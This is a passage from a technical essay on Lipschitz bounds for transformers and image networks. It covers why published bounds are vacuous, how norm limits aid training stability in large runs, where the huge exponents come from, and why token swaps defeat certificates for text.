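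A bound on how far a probability can move is non-trivial only if it is below 1. One brightness level is 1/255 of the pixel range, and softmax at least halves the bound, so a logit bound of L lets a probability move by up to L/510 when the input changes by one level. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's bound of twelve million gives about 23,500, far above 1. The network that Leino and colleagues trained for certification has a bound of 15.8, which gives 0.031 and would be a useful limit. The derivative bound is easy to compute for any such network, but it is informative only for a network trained to make it small.

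Hatfield-Dodds also objected that the derivative argument does not give a checkable proof about the rounded numbers that a computer actually uses. The best attempt at the prize exploited this rounding. A commenter named Maxwell proposed multiplying every pixel by 2^−149, the smallest positive 32-bit number, in the first layer. Pixels at brightness 127 or below then round to zero, and pixels at 128 or above round to 2^−149, which the next step scales back up to 1. The rest of the network receives a black-and-white image. Changing the last bit turns 127 into 126 and 128 into 129, which never moves a pixel across the threshold, so the largest possible change in any probability is exactly zero.

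In exact arithmetic, the same two steps cancel and leave the image unchanged, so the proof would fail. Hatfield-Dodds accepted the assumptions and said he would pay if the proof worked, but he thought it had little to do with any safety proof worth having, because it could not be extended to a network with some sensitivity. Maxwell agreed. He had also thought of the opposite trick, overfitting a network to two nearly identical images until the answer became 1. He promised to write the code if nobody found anything better. He did not return to it in his later comments on the site, and no record of a payment has turned up.

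Hatfield-Dodds (2024) still held this view three years later in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that conclusions which treat its floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. The objection about size applies mainly to exact verifiers, not to bounds computed by multiplying the norms of the layers. Rounding is a problem for Lipschitz certificates too, but a rounding error is itself a small change inside the network, and it stays small if the later layers have a Lipschitz bound near 1. If their bound is huge, the calculation cannot rule out that the error overwhelms the output.

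### What would count as tightening

One way to tighten a vacuous bound is to keep the same network and calculate more carefully. If x lies between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two terms of x − x as unrelated bounds the result between −1 and 1, while a program that tracks the connection gets zero. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross and his host discuss a similar effect in neural networks. Proofs about these networks are very hard, but they become much easier once researchers understand how the network works inside. This seems to work least well for the non-linear parts, which is discouraging for transformers because attention is non-linear.

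The other way is to change the network. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued in reply to Hatfield-Dodds that people will probably design architectures that make proofs easier, instead of proving things about architectures built only for capability. Enforced Lipschitz training is an attempt to do this.

A smaller exponent would not be enough to show that the reply is right, because a bound of 10^100 fails the same tests as one of 10^264. If the margin is 3 and the nearest token is 0.5 away in Euclidean distance, certifying a prediction against a switch to that token requires a bound no higher than about 4. Convincing evidence would be a language model that predicts text about as well as an unconstrained model of the same size, with a bound low enough to certify a measurable share of its correct predictions against a change of one token. A series of larger models whose bounds fell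 while their losses kept pace with those of ordinarily trained models would be weaker but still useful evidence.

A search could also produce evidence against the reply that a better calculation would tighten the bound. If it found two nearby inputs whose outputs differed by almost as much as the calculated bound allows, no calculation could lower the global bound much for that network, and a much lower bound would require different weights.

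## The view that norm limits are for training, not for certification

A third view is that limits on weight norms are worth having because they keep training stable and activations small, so the certified radius is the wrong way to judge them. In their survey, Brau and colleagues otherwise promote Lipschitz networks as a route to certificates, but they judge Lipschitz transformers "more suited to training stability rather than certification". They leave open whether training needs the Lipschitz property at all.

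The idea is older than enforced bounds. Qi and colleagues designed *LipsFormer* in 2023 to make vision transformers train stably, not to certify them. Their small model trained without warmup, the usual practice of starting with very small training steps. After 100 passes through ImageNet, it reached 81.6 percent accuracy, more than a comparable standard transformer reached after 300 passes with warmup.

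### Why large norms destabilize training

Large training runs sometimes suffer loss spikes, in which the loss jumps and may never recover. One common cause is growth in the attention scores, the scaled dot products of queries and keys. Suppose a token gives two earlier tokens scores of 10 and 9.9, so that they get 52 and 48 percent of its attention. If a training step raises the second score by 2 percent, the shares roughly swap, which is a small change. With scores of 1,000 and 990, the first token gets almost all the attention, and the same 2 percent rise shifts almost all of it to the second.

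A training step changes the weights while the text stays fixed, so stability depends on how strongly the output responds to the weights. Newhouse and colleagues point out that this sensitivity is closely linked to sensitivity to inputs. Suppose a step changes one matrix by 0.01 in spectral norm, and the vector entering it has length 1. The vector leaving the matrix then moves by at most 0.01. If the later layers together have a Lipschitz bound of 2, the final output moves by at most 0.02.

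The same argument weakens the theoretical case for this view. If the later layers have a bound of 10^200, the theorem limits the effect of a training step no better than it limits the effect of a changed prompt. A model with a huge bound may still train stably, but the only way to find out is to train it.

### Training without the usual safeguards

Engineers normally limit these quantities with extra operations inside the network. Besides layer normalization, many models use query-key normalization, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before taking their dot products. Some also pass the final logits through a tanh function so that they cannot exceed a set value. Newhouse and colleagues removed all three from their 145-million-parameter transformer. The model diverged without weight limits, but trained to the end when they capped the norm of every weight matrix at 1, 8 or 16.

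They also recorded the largest single activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens. It was 160 in the model with a cap of 16, whose Lipschitz bound is 10^264, and 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline with the same loss.

The weight limits probably explain only part of this gap. A second baseline, also without weight limits, peaked at 1,464. The first baseline uses an activation function that squares its positive inputs, so an input of 385 produces an output of about 148,000. The constrained models use a function that never enlarges its input.

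The figure of 160 was also measured on only one batch, so other inputs could exceed it. Only the model with a cap of 1 has a small proved upper bound, and its largest single entry was 14.

The experiment shows that weight limits can replace the usual safeguards, but not that they work better. The baseline also trained stably, and it needed only a quarter as many tokens to reach the same loss. On CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare, Newhouse and colleagues got their lowest losses from constrained models, but the speed advantage faded at 145 million parameters. They do not know whether training would stay stable at larger scales.

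### Small activations and low-precision arithmetic

Small activations could make models cheaper to train and run. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, but such numbers cover a narrower range or have coarser steps. Suppose a program stores activations as whole numbers from −127 to 127, with one scale factor for the whole set. If the largest activation is 148,480, each step is worth about 1,170, and every activation below 585 rounds to zero. If the largest is 160, each step is worth 1.26, and only those below 0.63 do. Floating-point formats handle a wide range better, but the usual 16-bit format cannot store numbers above 65,504.

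Newhouse and colleagues suggest this use. Their linear layers already multiplied matrices in an 8-bit format, but they did not test whether the constrained model tolerates lower precision than the baseline.

Some related evidence comes from *DriveZero* (2026), which compares a self-driving vision model's outputs in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic under three training methods. Shrinking the query and key weights whenever an attention score passed 1,000 gave a smaller average difference (0.004) than ordinary training or query-key normalization. This supports the general idea, though the method limits only two kinds of matrix and the model does not process text.

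### How Muon turns weight decay into a cap

The Muon optimizer makes a norm limit almost free. It sets all the singular values of an update to roughly the same size, at most the learning rate η, which is why weight decay λ caps a matrix's spectral norm at 1/λ. By the triangle inequality, a matrix of norm w ends a step of decay and update with a norm of at most

w·(1 − λη) + η,

which equals w when w = 1/λ. A matrix that starts above the cap must shrink toward it. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, a matrix that starts at norm 12 loses at least half of its excess over 10 in about 350 steps. Newhouse and colleagues credit Pethick and colleagues with noticing this in early 2025.

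*LionMuon* (2026) rewrites the step as a weighted average of the old matrix and a matrix of norm 1/λ. If the old matrix's norm is at most 1/λ, the new one's is too, because a weighted average of two matrices within a norm limit stays within it. This is a Frank-Wolfe step, a standard way to minimize a function inside a fixed region. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that Muon with weight decay converges to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a spectral-norm limit. The proof does not yet cover non-smooth loss functions or all practical learning rates.

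Training with Muon and weight decay therefore enforces a norm limit, intentionally or not, but the limit can be very loose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using Muon with a weight decay of λ = 0.1 for most of the weights and multiplying each update by 0.18 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. For a matrix with a longer side of 4,096, that multiplier raises the cap from 10 to about 115. Ten such matrices in a row would have a product bound of 4 × 10^20.

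Norms can become large in practice too. In *Musec* (2026), a medium-sized GPT-style model trained with plain Muon at a high learning rate reached spectral norms of 300 to 400. Two methods that clip singular values directly kept the norms below 10 for every type of matrix.

### What large training runs have adopted

Large training runs have adopted norm limits piecemeal, where some quantity was growing out of control. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an early case in a model with about one trillion parameters. In a smaller test run with plain Muon, attention scores had passed 1,000, so the team added a step called QK-Clip for the full run. After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest score that each attention head produced on the current batch. If a head reached 400 and the threshold is 100, it halves that head's query and key weights, so the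 same inputs would now give 100. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest scores stayed at the threshold early on, then fell below it after about 30 percent of training.

QK-Clip responds to the scores on one batch, so a different text could still produce higher scores. It also doesn't constrain the value and feed-forward matrices. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that enforcing a full Lipschitz bound might prevent loss spikes more directly at this scale, but no known trial has tested this. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a later model whose developers used QK-Clip but checked the scores only every ten steps. They raised the threshold from 100 to 200 for the long-text stage, which is reasonable for a training setting but would weaken a guarantee.

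DeepSeek applied a limit to the residual connections instead. It had been testing hyper-connections, which replace the single stream of vectors running through a transformer with several parallel streams and mix them at each layer with a learned matrix. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the combined mixing matrices magnified signals up to 3,000 times, and the loss surged about 12,000 steps into training. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) required each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. Matrices of this kind have a spectral norm of at most 1, and so do their products. The largest magnification fell to about 1.6, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections. With four streams, training took 6.7 percent longer.

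The magnification exceeds 1 because the software only approximates the constraint, by rescaling the rows and columns 20 times. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the combined norm under mHC grows with depth. An error of this size matters little for training, but a certificate that assumed a norm of 1 would be false.

Even an exact constraint would not give these connections a Lipschitz bound of 1, because the network computes each mixing matrix from its current input. Suppose two streams hold the values 0 and 100. One permitted matrix leaves them in place, and another swaps them. Neither makes the signal larger, but if a slight change in the input switches the network from the first matrix to the second, the output changes by about 141.

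DeepSeek-V4 combines these residual connections with Muon and with normalized queries and keys, which made QK-Clip unnecessary. Loss spikes still occurred, and DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the feed-forward layers and stopped them with two further measures. One clamps values inside those layers, holding one component between −10 and 10. The other uses slightly older weights to choose which parts of the network process each token. DeepSeek writes that it cannot yet fully explain in theory why these measures work.

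Optimizers that keep the weights exactly on a manifold, such as the set of orthogonal matrices, have so far scaled furthest on images, with LipNeXt. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) cites two 2025 proposals for doing this with Muon, one by Jeremy Bernstein, a co-author of Newhouse. There is no known report of a large language-model training run with such an optimizer.

No Lipschitz certificate has been published for any of these large models. Their developers present the norm limits as aids to stability, and a certificate would be impossible for at least two of the designs. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small feed-forward networks. When two of these networks tie for the last place in the router's selection, an arbitrarily small change in the token's vector can replace one with the other. The output then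 generally jumps, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz bound.

### How much depends on the norms

Stable training may not require norm limits. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) proposes limiting how fast the attention scores change, without limiting their size. A change to the query weights affects the scores more when the key weights are large, so the method lowers the learning rate of the query weights as the key weights grow, and vice versa. It outperformed QK-Clip with the compressed form of attention that Kimi K2 uses. If such methods still work in the largest runs, the training benefit will be a weaker reason to limit norms.

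People who value norm limits for training can agree with the sceptics that a bound of 10^264 certifies nothing about a model's answers. They can also agree with the optimists that the theorems are sound, and that a good model trained with every norm at 1 would automatically have a small bound. But training gives engineers little reason to keep every norm at 1. Newhouse and colleagues raised their cap from 1 to 16 to match the baseline's loss, and the model still trained stably. Once training is stable, a tighter cap only reduces accuracy, so engineers who limit norms only to help training are unlikely to get a bound small enough to certify anything.

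## Is the huge constant a fact about the model or about the bound?

A bound of 10^264 may mean that the model really is that sensitive to some inputs, in which case only different weights would help, or that the calculation overestimates its sensitivity. The published formulas are simple enough that we can work out which parts of the network produce the number.

### Language models with an enforced bound

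Newhouse and colleagues trained language models at two scales. The smaller ones have 2 million parameters in three blocks and predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The model with a bound below 2 gets 60 percent of characters right. Allowing a bound of about 6 lowered the best loss from 1.29 to 1.20. To reach these losses, they had to make the earlier layers learn more slowly than the later ones, and they don't know why.

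The larger models have 145 million parameters and learn from web text. In the table, accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct, and the last column gives the largest activation on a sample of text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | 0.7 | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
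| Second baseline | none | 0.7 | 37.4 | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 0.7 | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |
| Cap 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Cap 8, hard cap | 10^105 | 0.7 | 34.8 | 3.810 | 71 |
| Cap 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7 | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Cap 8, spectral normalization | 10^134 | 0.7 | 36.2 | 3.582 | 103 |
| Cap 16, spectral normalization | 10^264 | 2.8 | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

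The hard and soft caps are two versions of singular-value capping, and the hard cap follows the ideal more closely. The only model with a small bound is also the weakest. Its loss of 5.047 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the tuned baseline.

No known larger language model has an enforced bound on the whole network, but some have limits on individual matrices. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) holds the hidden weight matrices of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a spectral-norm constraint. *MuonGS* (2026) applies looser norm control to models of 160 and 400 million parameters. Those models keep the normalization layers that Newhouse and colleagues removed, and they use an activation function that squares its positive inputs and so has no global Lipschitz bound. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses what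 it calls a Lipschitz-optimizer to train models on artificial languages unlike any that people speak. Limits on single matrices are not enough to bound the whole network, because its bound also depends on how the layers combine.

### From weight norms to a bound

The calculation by Newhouse and colleagues goes through the network twice. The first pass computes the ceiling on the activations, starting from embeddings with an RMS norm of at most 1. Let σ be the cap on each matrix, meaning the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's RMS norm. Each layer then raises the ceiling as follows:

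- In a feed-forward layer, the vector passes through two matrices and the rescaled activation function, so the layer's output can be up to σ²/1.1289 times as large as its input.
- In an attention layer, the vector passes through the value and output matrices, and the design divides the result by 3, so the factor is σ²/3. Averaging the value vectors cannot make them larger.
- Each of the 24 residual connections adds 23/24 of the old vector to 1/24 of the layer's output.

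With a cap of 8, an attention layer can multiply its input by 64/3 ≈ 21.3. After the residual connection, the ceiling rises by a factor of only (23 + 21.3)/24 ≈ 1.85. The corresponding factor for a feed-forward layer is 3.32. A block with one layer of each kind therefore multiplies the ceiling by 6.1, and twelve blocks by about 3 billion. With a cap of 16, each block multiplies it by 47 and twelve blocks by about 10^20.

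The second pass tracks how far a change in the input can spread. A feed-forward layer multiplies the change by at most σ²/1.1289. (Dividing by 1.1289 is a mistake in this pass, but it changes the final exponent by less than 1.) For attention, a change in the input alters the queries, keys and values by up to σ times as much each, or 3σ in total. The bound for attention multiplies this by the size of the values times the size of the queries or keys. Each of these can be as large as σ·a, where a is the ceiling from the first pass. The output matrix adds another factor of σ, and the division by 3 cancels the 3. An attention layer therefore has the bound

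σ⁴ · a²,

as long as σ·a is at least 1.

With a cap of 8, the first attention layer has a bound of 8⁴ = 4,096, which the residual connection reduces to about 172. By the second attention layer, the ceiling has risen to 6.1, so the bound after the residual connection is about 6,400. By the twelfth, the ceiling is about 460 million and the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹.

### Where the exponent comes from

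The product of all 24 factors gives a rough estimate of the published bounds. It assumes that every matrix is at its cap and leaves out the last matrix and the final scaling of the logits. The table shows how much each part adds to the exponent.

| Source of the exponent | Cap 8 | Cap 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the 12 attention layers | 27 | 41 |
| Squared activation ceilings in those layers | 104 | 221 |
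| The 12 feed-forward layers | 6 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 137 | 274 |
| Published value, spectral normalization | 134 | 264 |

The squared ceilings account for between 75 and 80 percent of the exponent. The feed-forward layers alone would give a bound of about 10^6 or 10^12.

The estimates are close to the published values but not exact. The published description of the first pass omits the division by 3, but without it the estimates would be 176 and 328, which are far off. If every matrix exceeded its cap by the 10 percent that spectral normalization allowed, the estimates would rise to 153 and 296. Therefore, some matrices probably ended training below their caps, or another setting, such as the scale of the attention scores, lowered the bound.

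The other two models with a cap of 8 have published exponents of 105 and 110. The formulas give these values if the matrix norms average about 6.5 or 6.7, which is plausible because both capping methods tend to keep norms under the target. With a cap of 1, almost every factor is at most 1, so the bound is roughly the final scaling of the logits, which was 8 in that model. An overshoot of 10 percent raises this to about the published value of 10.

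The small Shakespeare model fits less well. Its matrix norms were capped at around 2, and if every matrix reached that cap, the same formulas would give a bound of about 2,000. A bound below 2 requires an average norm of about 1.2, or much smaller attention scores.

The estimates also cover caps between 1 and 8. For the larger model, a cap of 2 would give a bound of about 10^7, and a cap of 4 would give about 10^49. Even relaxing the cap slightly therefore makes the bound very large.

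Depth has a similar effect. Each attention layer adds a term to the exponent, and the terms get larger with depth because the ceiling grows from layer to layer. If each residual connection kept its weight of 1/24, doubling the number of connections to 48 would raise the exponent from 137 to about 501, nearly the fourfold increase that quadratic growth would produce. However, the design lowers the weight as the network gets deeper, and with a weight of 1/48 the exponent would be about 324.

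### A number too large for the running program

The first pass of the calculation shows that the constant 10^264 does not describe how the program behaves. With a cap of 16, the final activations can reach at most about 10^20. The last matrix and logit scaling raise this limit to about 10^22, so no two outputs can differ by much more than that. For the output to change 10^264 times as much as the input, the two inputs would have to be within about 10^−241 of each other, a difference too small for 32-bit numbers to represent.

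For the same reason, the first pass gives a better limit on the effect of changing a whole token. For an embedding change of size 1, the Lipschitz bound limits the change in the logits to 10^264, while the ceiling limits it to about 10^22. Both limits are far too large to be useful, but the gap between them shows that most of the exponent comes from the method.

The activation ceiling of 10^20 is probably loose as well, since the largest activation measured in this model was 160. An activation could reach the ceiling only if every layer stretched its input by the maximum factor. Ordinary text evidently does not come close to this, but measuring one batch of text does not rule out that some other input does.

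If no vector entering an attention layer had an RMS norm above 160, the attention layers would add about 94 to the exponent instead of 262, and the whole bound would be about 10^106. Applying the same limit to the queries, keys and values as well would lower the bound to about 10^77. If every vector entering attention had norm 1, the bound would still be about 10^53, because the weights alone contribute that much.

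An engineer could turn the first of these estimates into a proved bound by clamping every entry of the vectors that enter attention to between −160 and 160. A clamp never moves two vectors further apart, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and this one would not change the model's output on the measured batch. It would remove more than 150 orders of magnitude from the bound with almost no downside, but the resulting bound of 10^106 would still be too large to guarantee anything about text.

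### Measuring sensitivity from below

The other way to estimate the true constant is to change inputs and measure how much the output changes. Researchers have done this for parts of transformers, and the results differ between parts.

In real language models, softmax can be nearly as sensitive as its proved bound allows. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) changed the attention scores that GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 produced on ordinary test questions. The largest ratios of output change to input change were 0.4999 and 0.4995, and the proved limit is 0.5. The looseness in the bound for the whole model must therefore come from other components or from how the calculation combines them.

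Castin and colleagues tested whole attention layers on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. The local constant grew as the fourth root of the number of tokens in BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, but not in the trained GPT-2. In the trained model it sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because the vectors after normalization were larger for longer texts.

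The inputs built to produce square-root growth consist of identical tokens except for one, which points the same way at twice the length or points the opposite way. In the BERT models, these artificial tokens were about as large as real ones, so the steep slopes did not depend on unrealistic sizes. By contrast, an input whose tokens are all identical can have a local constant of only 1.

At 100 tokens, the square root of the token count is 10 and the fourth root is about 3.2. If the constants differed only in this way, the gap would compound over twelve layers to a factor of about a million, which is substantial but far smaller than 10^264. The bound by Newhouse and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of tokens, because it uses the largest change at any one token.

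Rounding errors provide evidence about whole networks, since each error acts like a small change to the activations and the later layers can magnify it. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, proved a worst-case limit on the final relative error that grows exponentially with the number of blocks. For blocks of width d that all have the same weights, the growth factor per block is

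1 + 4·√d · s · κ,

where s measures the size of the product of the key and query matrices, and κ is the ratio of that product's largest singular value to its smallest. With d = 20, s = 1 and κ = 10, the factor is about 180, which compounds to 10^90 over 40 blocks. They acknowledge that it is a generous overestimate.

They also simulated 5,000 transformers with random weights, each with 40 blocks and a width of 20. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, which suggests that exponential growth can occur in deep transformers and is not only a product of worst-case proofs. However, a few very large errors dominated the mean, and the median was orders of magnitude lower.

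In another simulation, they varied the size of the key-query product. Doubling it roughly doubled the error in networks of 10 blocks and quadrupled it in networks of 20. The theoretical limit can grow much faster, by a factor of up to 2^10 for 10 blocks and 2^20 for 20. These were tiny networks with random weights, and training could make real ones more or less sensitive.

None of these measurements can replace a proved bound. A measured slope is only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat except for one ramp, a millionth wide, where it climbs by 1. Its Lipschitz constant is a million, and an attacker who knew where the ramp was could use it, but slopes measured at 1,000 random points would have a 99.9 percent chance of all being zero.

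Searching for inputs with a large local constant is better than sampling at random, but a search can also miss the worst ones. Castin and colleagues first tried gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that raises the local constant fastest. It worked poorly, so they used their theory to construct the inputs instead. If they had relied on the search, they would have underestimated how large attention's local constant can get.

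A measurement is most useful alongside a proof, because the measurement gives a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant and the proof gives an upper limit. For the image network by Leino and colleagues, these limits were 11.0 and 15.8, so a better calculation could not have lowered the bound by much. For the 145-million-parameter transformer, the upper limit is 10^264 and there is no published lower limit.

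Finding a lower limit would take little compute. *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, the project's public collection of data and models, includes the Shakespeare transformer but not the larger models. However, Newhouse and colleagues have released the code, and they report that a larger model takes only five to ten minutes to train on eight H100 chips. If a search found a slope of a million, that would rule out a useful global bound for this model, whereas a slope of 50 would leave room for a useful certificate.

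### Tighter calculations for the same network

The product rule misses cases where one layer shrinks the direction that the previous layer stretched. Analysing several layers together can therefore tighten the bound, even with a ReLU between them.

Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization over matrices, can find such savings automatically. Newhouse and colleagues point to a 2019 method by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues as a way to tighten bounds like theirs. It uses the fact that the slope of an activation function lies within a known range, such as 0 to 1 for ReLU, and searches for the smallest bound consistent with all the weights at once. The computation required rises steeply with the number of neurons. The method was also designed for feed-forward networks and does not apply directly to attention, because attention multiplies parts of its input together.

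With a cap of 16 on each matrix, the product rule allows a pair of neighbouring matrices to stretch a vector by a factor of up to 256. If a joint analysis proved that no feed-forward pair, and no pair of value and output matrices, stretches a vector by more than 16, the bound would fall from an estimated 10^274 to roughly 10^64. That would still be about 60 orders of magnitude too large to certify a change of one token.

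A local bound is another option, because it can use the activations that one prompt produces instead of allowing for the worst case. The slopes that Castin and colleagues measured are not yet local bounds, because each describes a single point. A certificate would also have to limit how much the slope can rise between that point and the edge of the certified region.

Local bounds are easiest to prove in very small regions, where the activations can hardly change. For text, the region has to reach at least the nearest other token. As the region grows, the activations can vary more, and the calculation gets closer to the global one. A local bound also needs a new calculation for every prompt, so it loses one of the main advantages of Lipschitz certificates.

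### Transformers with a small bound by design

Researchers can also design the network so that the simple calculation already gives a small number. The weighted residual connections were meant to do this, and they do when every layer has bound 1. They also help when the layers' bounds are slightly higher. If every layer has bound 2, then 24 connections give (1 + 1/24)^24 ≈ 2.7, and the result stays below e ≈ 2.72 however many connections there are.

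In a transformer, this protection fails once norms exceed 1, because the attention layers' bounds grow with the square of the activations, and the activations grow from block to block. The weight of 1/24 divides each attention layer's bound by about 24, but with a cap of 16, the rising ceiling on the activations makes that bound about 2,200 times larger with each successive block. Newhouse and colleagues write that they could not reach high performance without relaxing the limit of 1, so they did not fully solve the problem of growth with depth.

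It would be simpler to divide each attention layer's output by its Lipschitz bound, but the right divisor depends on the length of the text. Castin and colleagues give a bound that holds for any number of tokens,

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²),

where R is the largest length of a token vector, V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices. If both matrices have norm 1 and R = 2, the bound is about 39,000. Their other bound, which depends on the number of tokens, is only about 140 for a text of 100 tokens. A model that divided by 39,000 would shrink the output of attention on short texts nearly 280 times more than necessary. They warn that this would severely limit what the layer could compute.

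The short-step attention layer by Furuya and colleagues avoids this division, at least for changes to the token it is updating. But its step can be no longer than 2/r², where r is the largest length that a token vector can have after multiplication by the layer's weight matrix, so one layer can move a token by at most 2/r. If r is 1, the token can move by up to 2, but if the best available ceiling for r is 100, it can move by only 0.02. A loose ceiling therefore makes the layer weaker instead of making the bound larger. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that these ceilings are hard to estimate precisely and may be hard to certify in practice.

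They also describe an anonymous conference submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, that starts from the same idea but takes a different kind of step. Its layer uses proximal maps, which move a point to the minimum of a convex function plus a penalty for the distance moved. For a fixed convex function, such a step never moves two points farther apart, however long it is, but computing it generally requires solving a small minimization problem.

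*LipSSM* (2026) proves a Lipschitz bound of 1 for a state-space model, which uses no attention and instead reads a sequence in order, carrying a running summary forward. The bound holds for every possible setting of the model's weights. To check the theorem, the researchers searched over both inputs and weights for the steepest slope, and every slope they found was below 1. The search alone could not have proved the bound, because it could have missed a steeper slope.

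No known language model built in any of these three ways matches an ordinary one of 145 million parameters. Furuya and colleagues proved that their design is as flexible as its bounds allow for functions that output a single number. If such a function is continuous and has bound 1 in the current token and some chosen bound C in the context, one of their transformers with the same two bounds can approximate it as closely as desired on a bounded region of inputs. The proof does not yet extend to functions with many outputs, such as a language model's logits. If it did, an accuracy gap between a language model of this design and an ordinary one would have to come from training, limited size or the bounds themselves, not from this way of enforcing them.

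## What counts as a small change when the input is text

Even a small Lipschitz bound on a transformer only limits the effect of small changes to its input, and a language model's user cannot make small changes. Changing a token replaces its whole embedding, and no text can produce the infinitely many vectors between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog". A certificate that fails the nearest-token test covers only the original prompt and vectors like these, so it guarantees nothing about any other prompt.

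### Who can change an embedding directly

Many language models also accept images. In a common design, an encoder network turns the image into vectors that are placed among the token embeddings. A slight change to the pixels slightly changes those vectors. An attacker therefore has the same fine control over the input as with an image classifier, and a Lipschitz bound is just as relevant, provided we multiply it by the encoder's bound.

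Prompt tuning can also give a model input vectors that match no token. A developer searches for a few vectors that improve the model at some task and puts them in front of the user's text. If a company let customers upload such vectors, customers could choose any values the service accepted and would have no reason to keep the change small.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also give it arbitrary vectors as input. But they can edit the weights too, and the bound holds only for the weights it was calculated from.

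Rounding is the most ordinary case. Suppose an engineer compresses an embedding table by storing each entry, between −4 and 4, as one of 256 evenly spaced values. No entry is off by more than 0.016, so no embedding moves by more than 0.016 in RMS norm. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the logits move by at most 0.16 in RMS norm, even if the embedding of every token in the prompt changes. This is a meaningful guarantee about rounding error, but it doesn't cover any change a user might make to the text.

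### Swapping one token in the 10-Lipschitz model

Newhouse and colleagues trained a 145-million-parameter model with every matrix capped at 1. The model has a Lipschitz bound of 10, and its embeddings have RMS norm 1. Two embeddings are about 1.4 apart if their directions are unrelated, and 2 apart if they point in opposite directions. The bound therefore allows one swapped token to move the logits by 14 to 20 in RMS norm.

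The Lipschitz bound on the effect of replacing a token is close to, or above, the largest change the model can make to its logits. Newhouse and colleagues report that no activation in the model exceeds RMS norm 1, and the final scaling multiplies the logits by 8. If the last matrix also obeys its cap, the logits have an RMS norm of at most 8, so no two outputs are more than 16 apart. If that matrix exceeded its cap by 10 percent, the maximum distance would be about 18. The bound therefore rules out only the very largest changes when the new token is unrelated to the old one, and none when it is opposite.

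Bounding the activations layer by layer gives a tighter limit on how far two outputs can differ than the Lipschitz bound of 14, so the Lipschitz bound adds no information here. With every norm at 1, an attention layer's output is at most a third as large as its input, and a feed-forward layer's is at most 0.89 times as large. After 24 residual connections, the upper bound on the activations has fallen from 1 to about 0.67. The logits then stay within 5.4 of zero, and two outputs can differ by at most 11. If every matrix exceeds its cap by 10 percent, that limit rises to 13.5, which is still below 14.

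The figure of 10 may also depend on details of the model or the calculation. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis on the same work from a few months before the paper, gave a bound of 600 for a 145-million-parameter model with the same 21 percent accuracy. At that bound, one swap could move the logits by about 850.

A certificate needs a limit on how far each logit can move, and the RMS norm gives only a weak one when the vocabulary is large. Models built on this code usually have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so if the logits move by 14 in RMS norm, a single logit could move by 14 × √50,304, or more than 3,000.

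The factor of 224 disappears if we bound the network only up to its last matrix and then compare rows of that matrix, as Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed. Let h be the final activation vector, and let w be the row for the top token minus the row for another token. The top token's lead is 8·(w·h), which is at most 8·‖w‖·‖h‖ in Euclidean norms. If a swap can move h by up to D, it can reduce the lead by up to 8·‖w‖·D. A certificate requires the lead to be larger than this reduction, which is possible only if D is smaller than ‖h‖.

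The RMS norm of h is at most 0.67. The network up to the last matrix has a Lipschitz bound of about 1, so D is about as large as the distance between the two embeddings. A certificate can therefore cover a swap only if the embeddings are less than 0.67 apart, which means a cosine similarity above 0.78. The 10 percent overshoot raises both quantities and leaves this threshold about the same. Pairs such as "color" and "colour" might be that close, but Newhouse and colleagues do not report the distances between embeddings.

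Their small Shakespeare model has a bound below 2 and a vocabulary of only 65 characters, so it should be easier to certify. If its embeddings are also about 1.4 apart, a swap can move its logits by up to 2.8 in RMS norm, and a certificate would require a margin of 2.8 × √(2 × 65) ≈ 32. The model would have to assign its top character about 10^14 times the probability of the next one.

### One swap costs as much as a hundred

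The norm is part of the problem, so a smaller constant would not fix this. The max-token RMS norm measures the distance between two prompts of equal length only at the position where they differ most. If all token embeddings were 1.4 apart, replacing one token would move a prompt by 1.4, and so would replacing every token.

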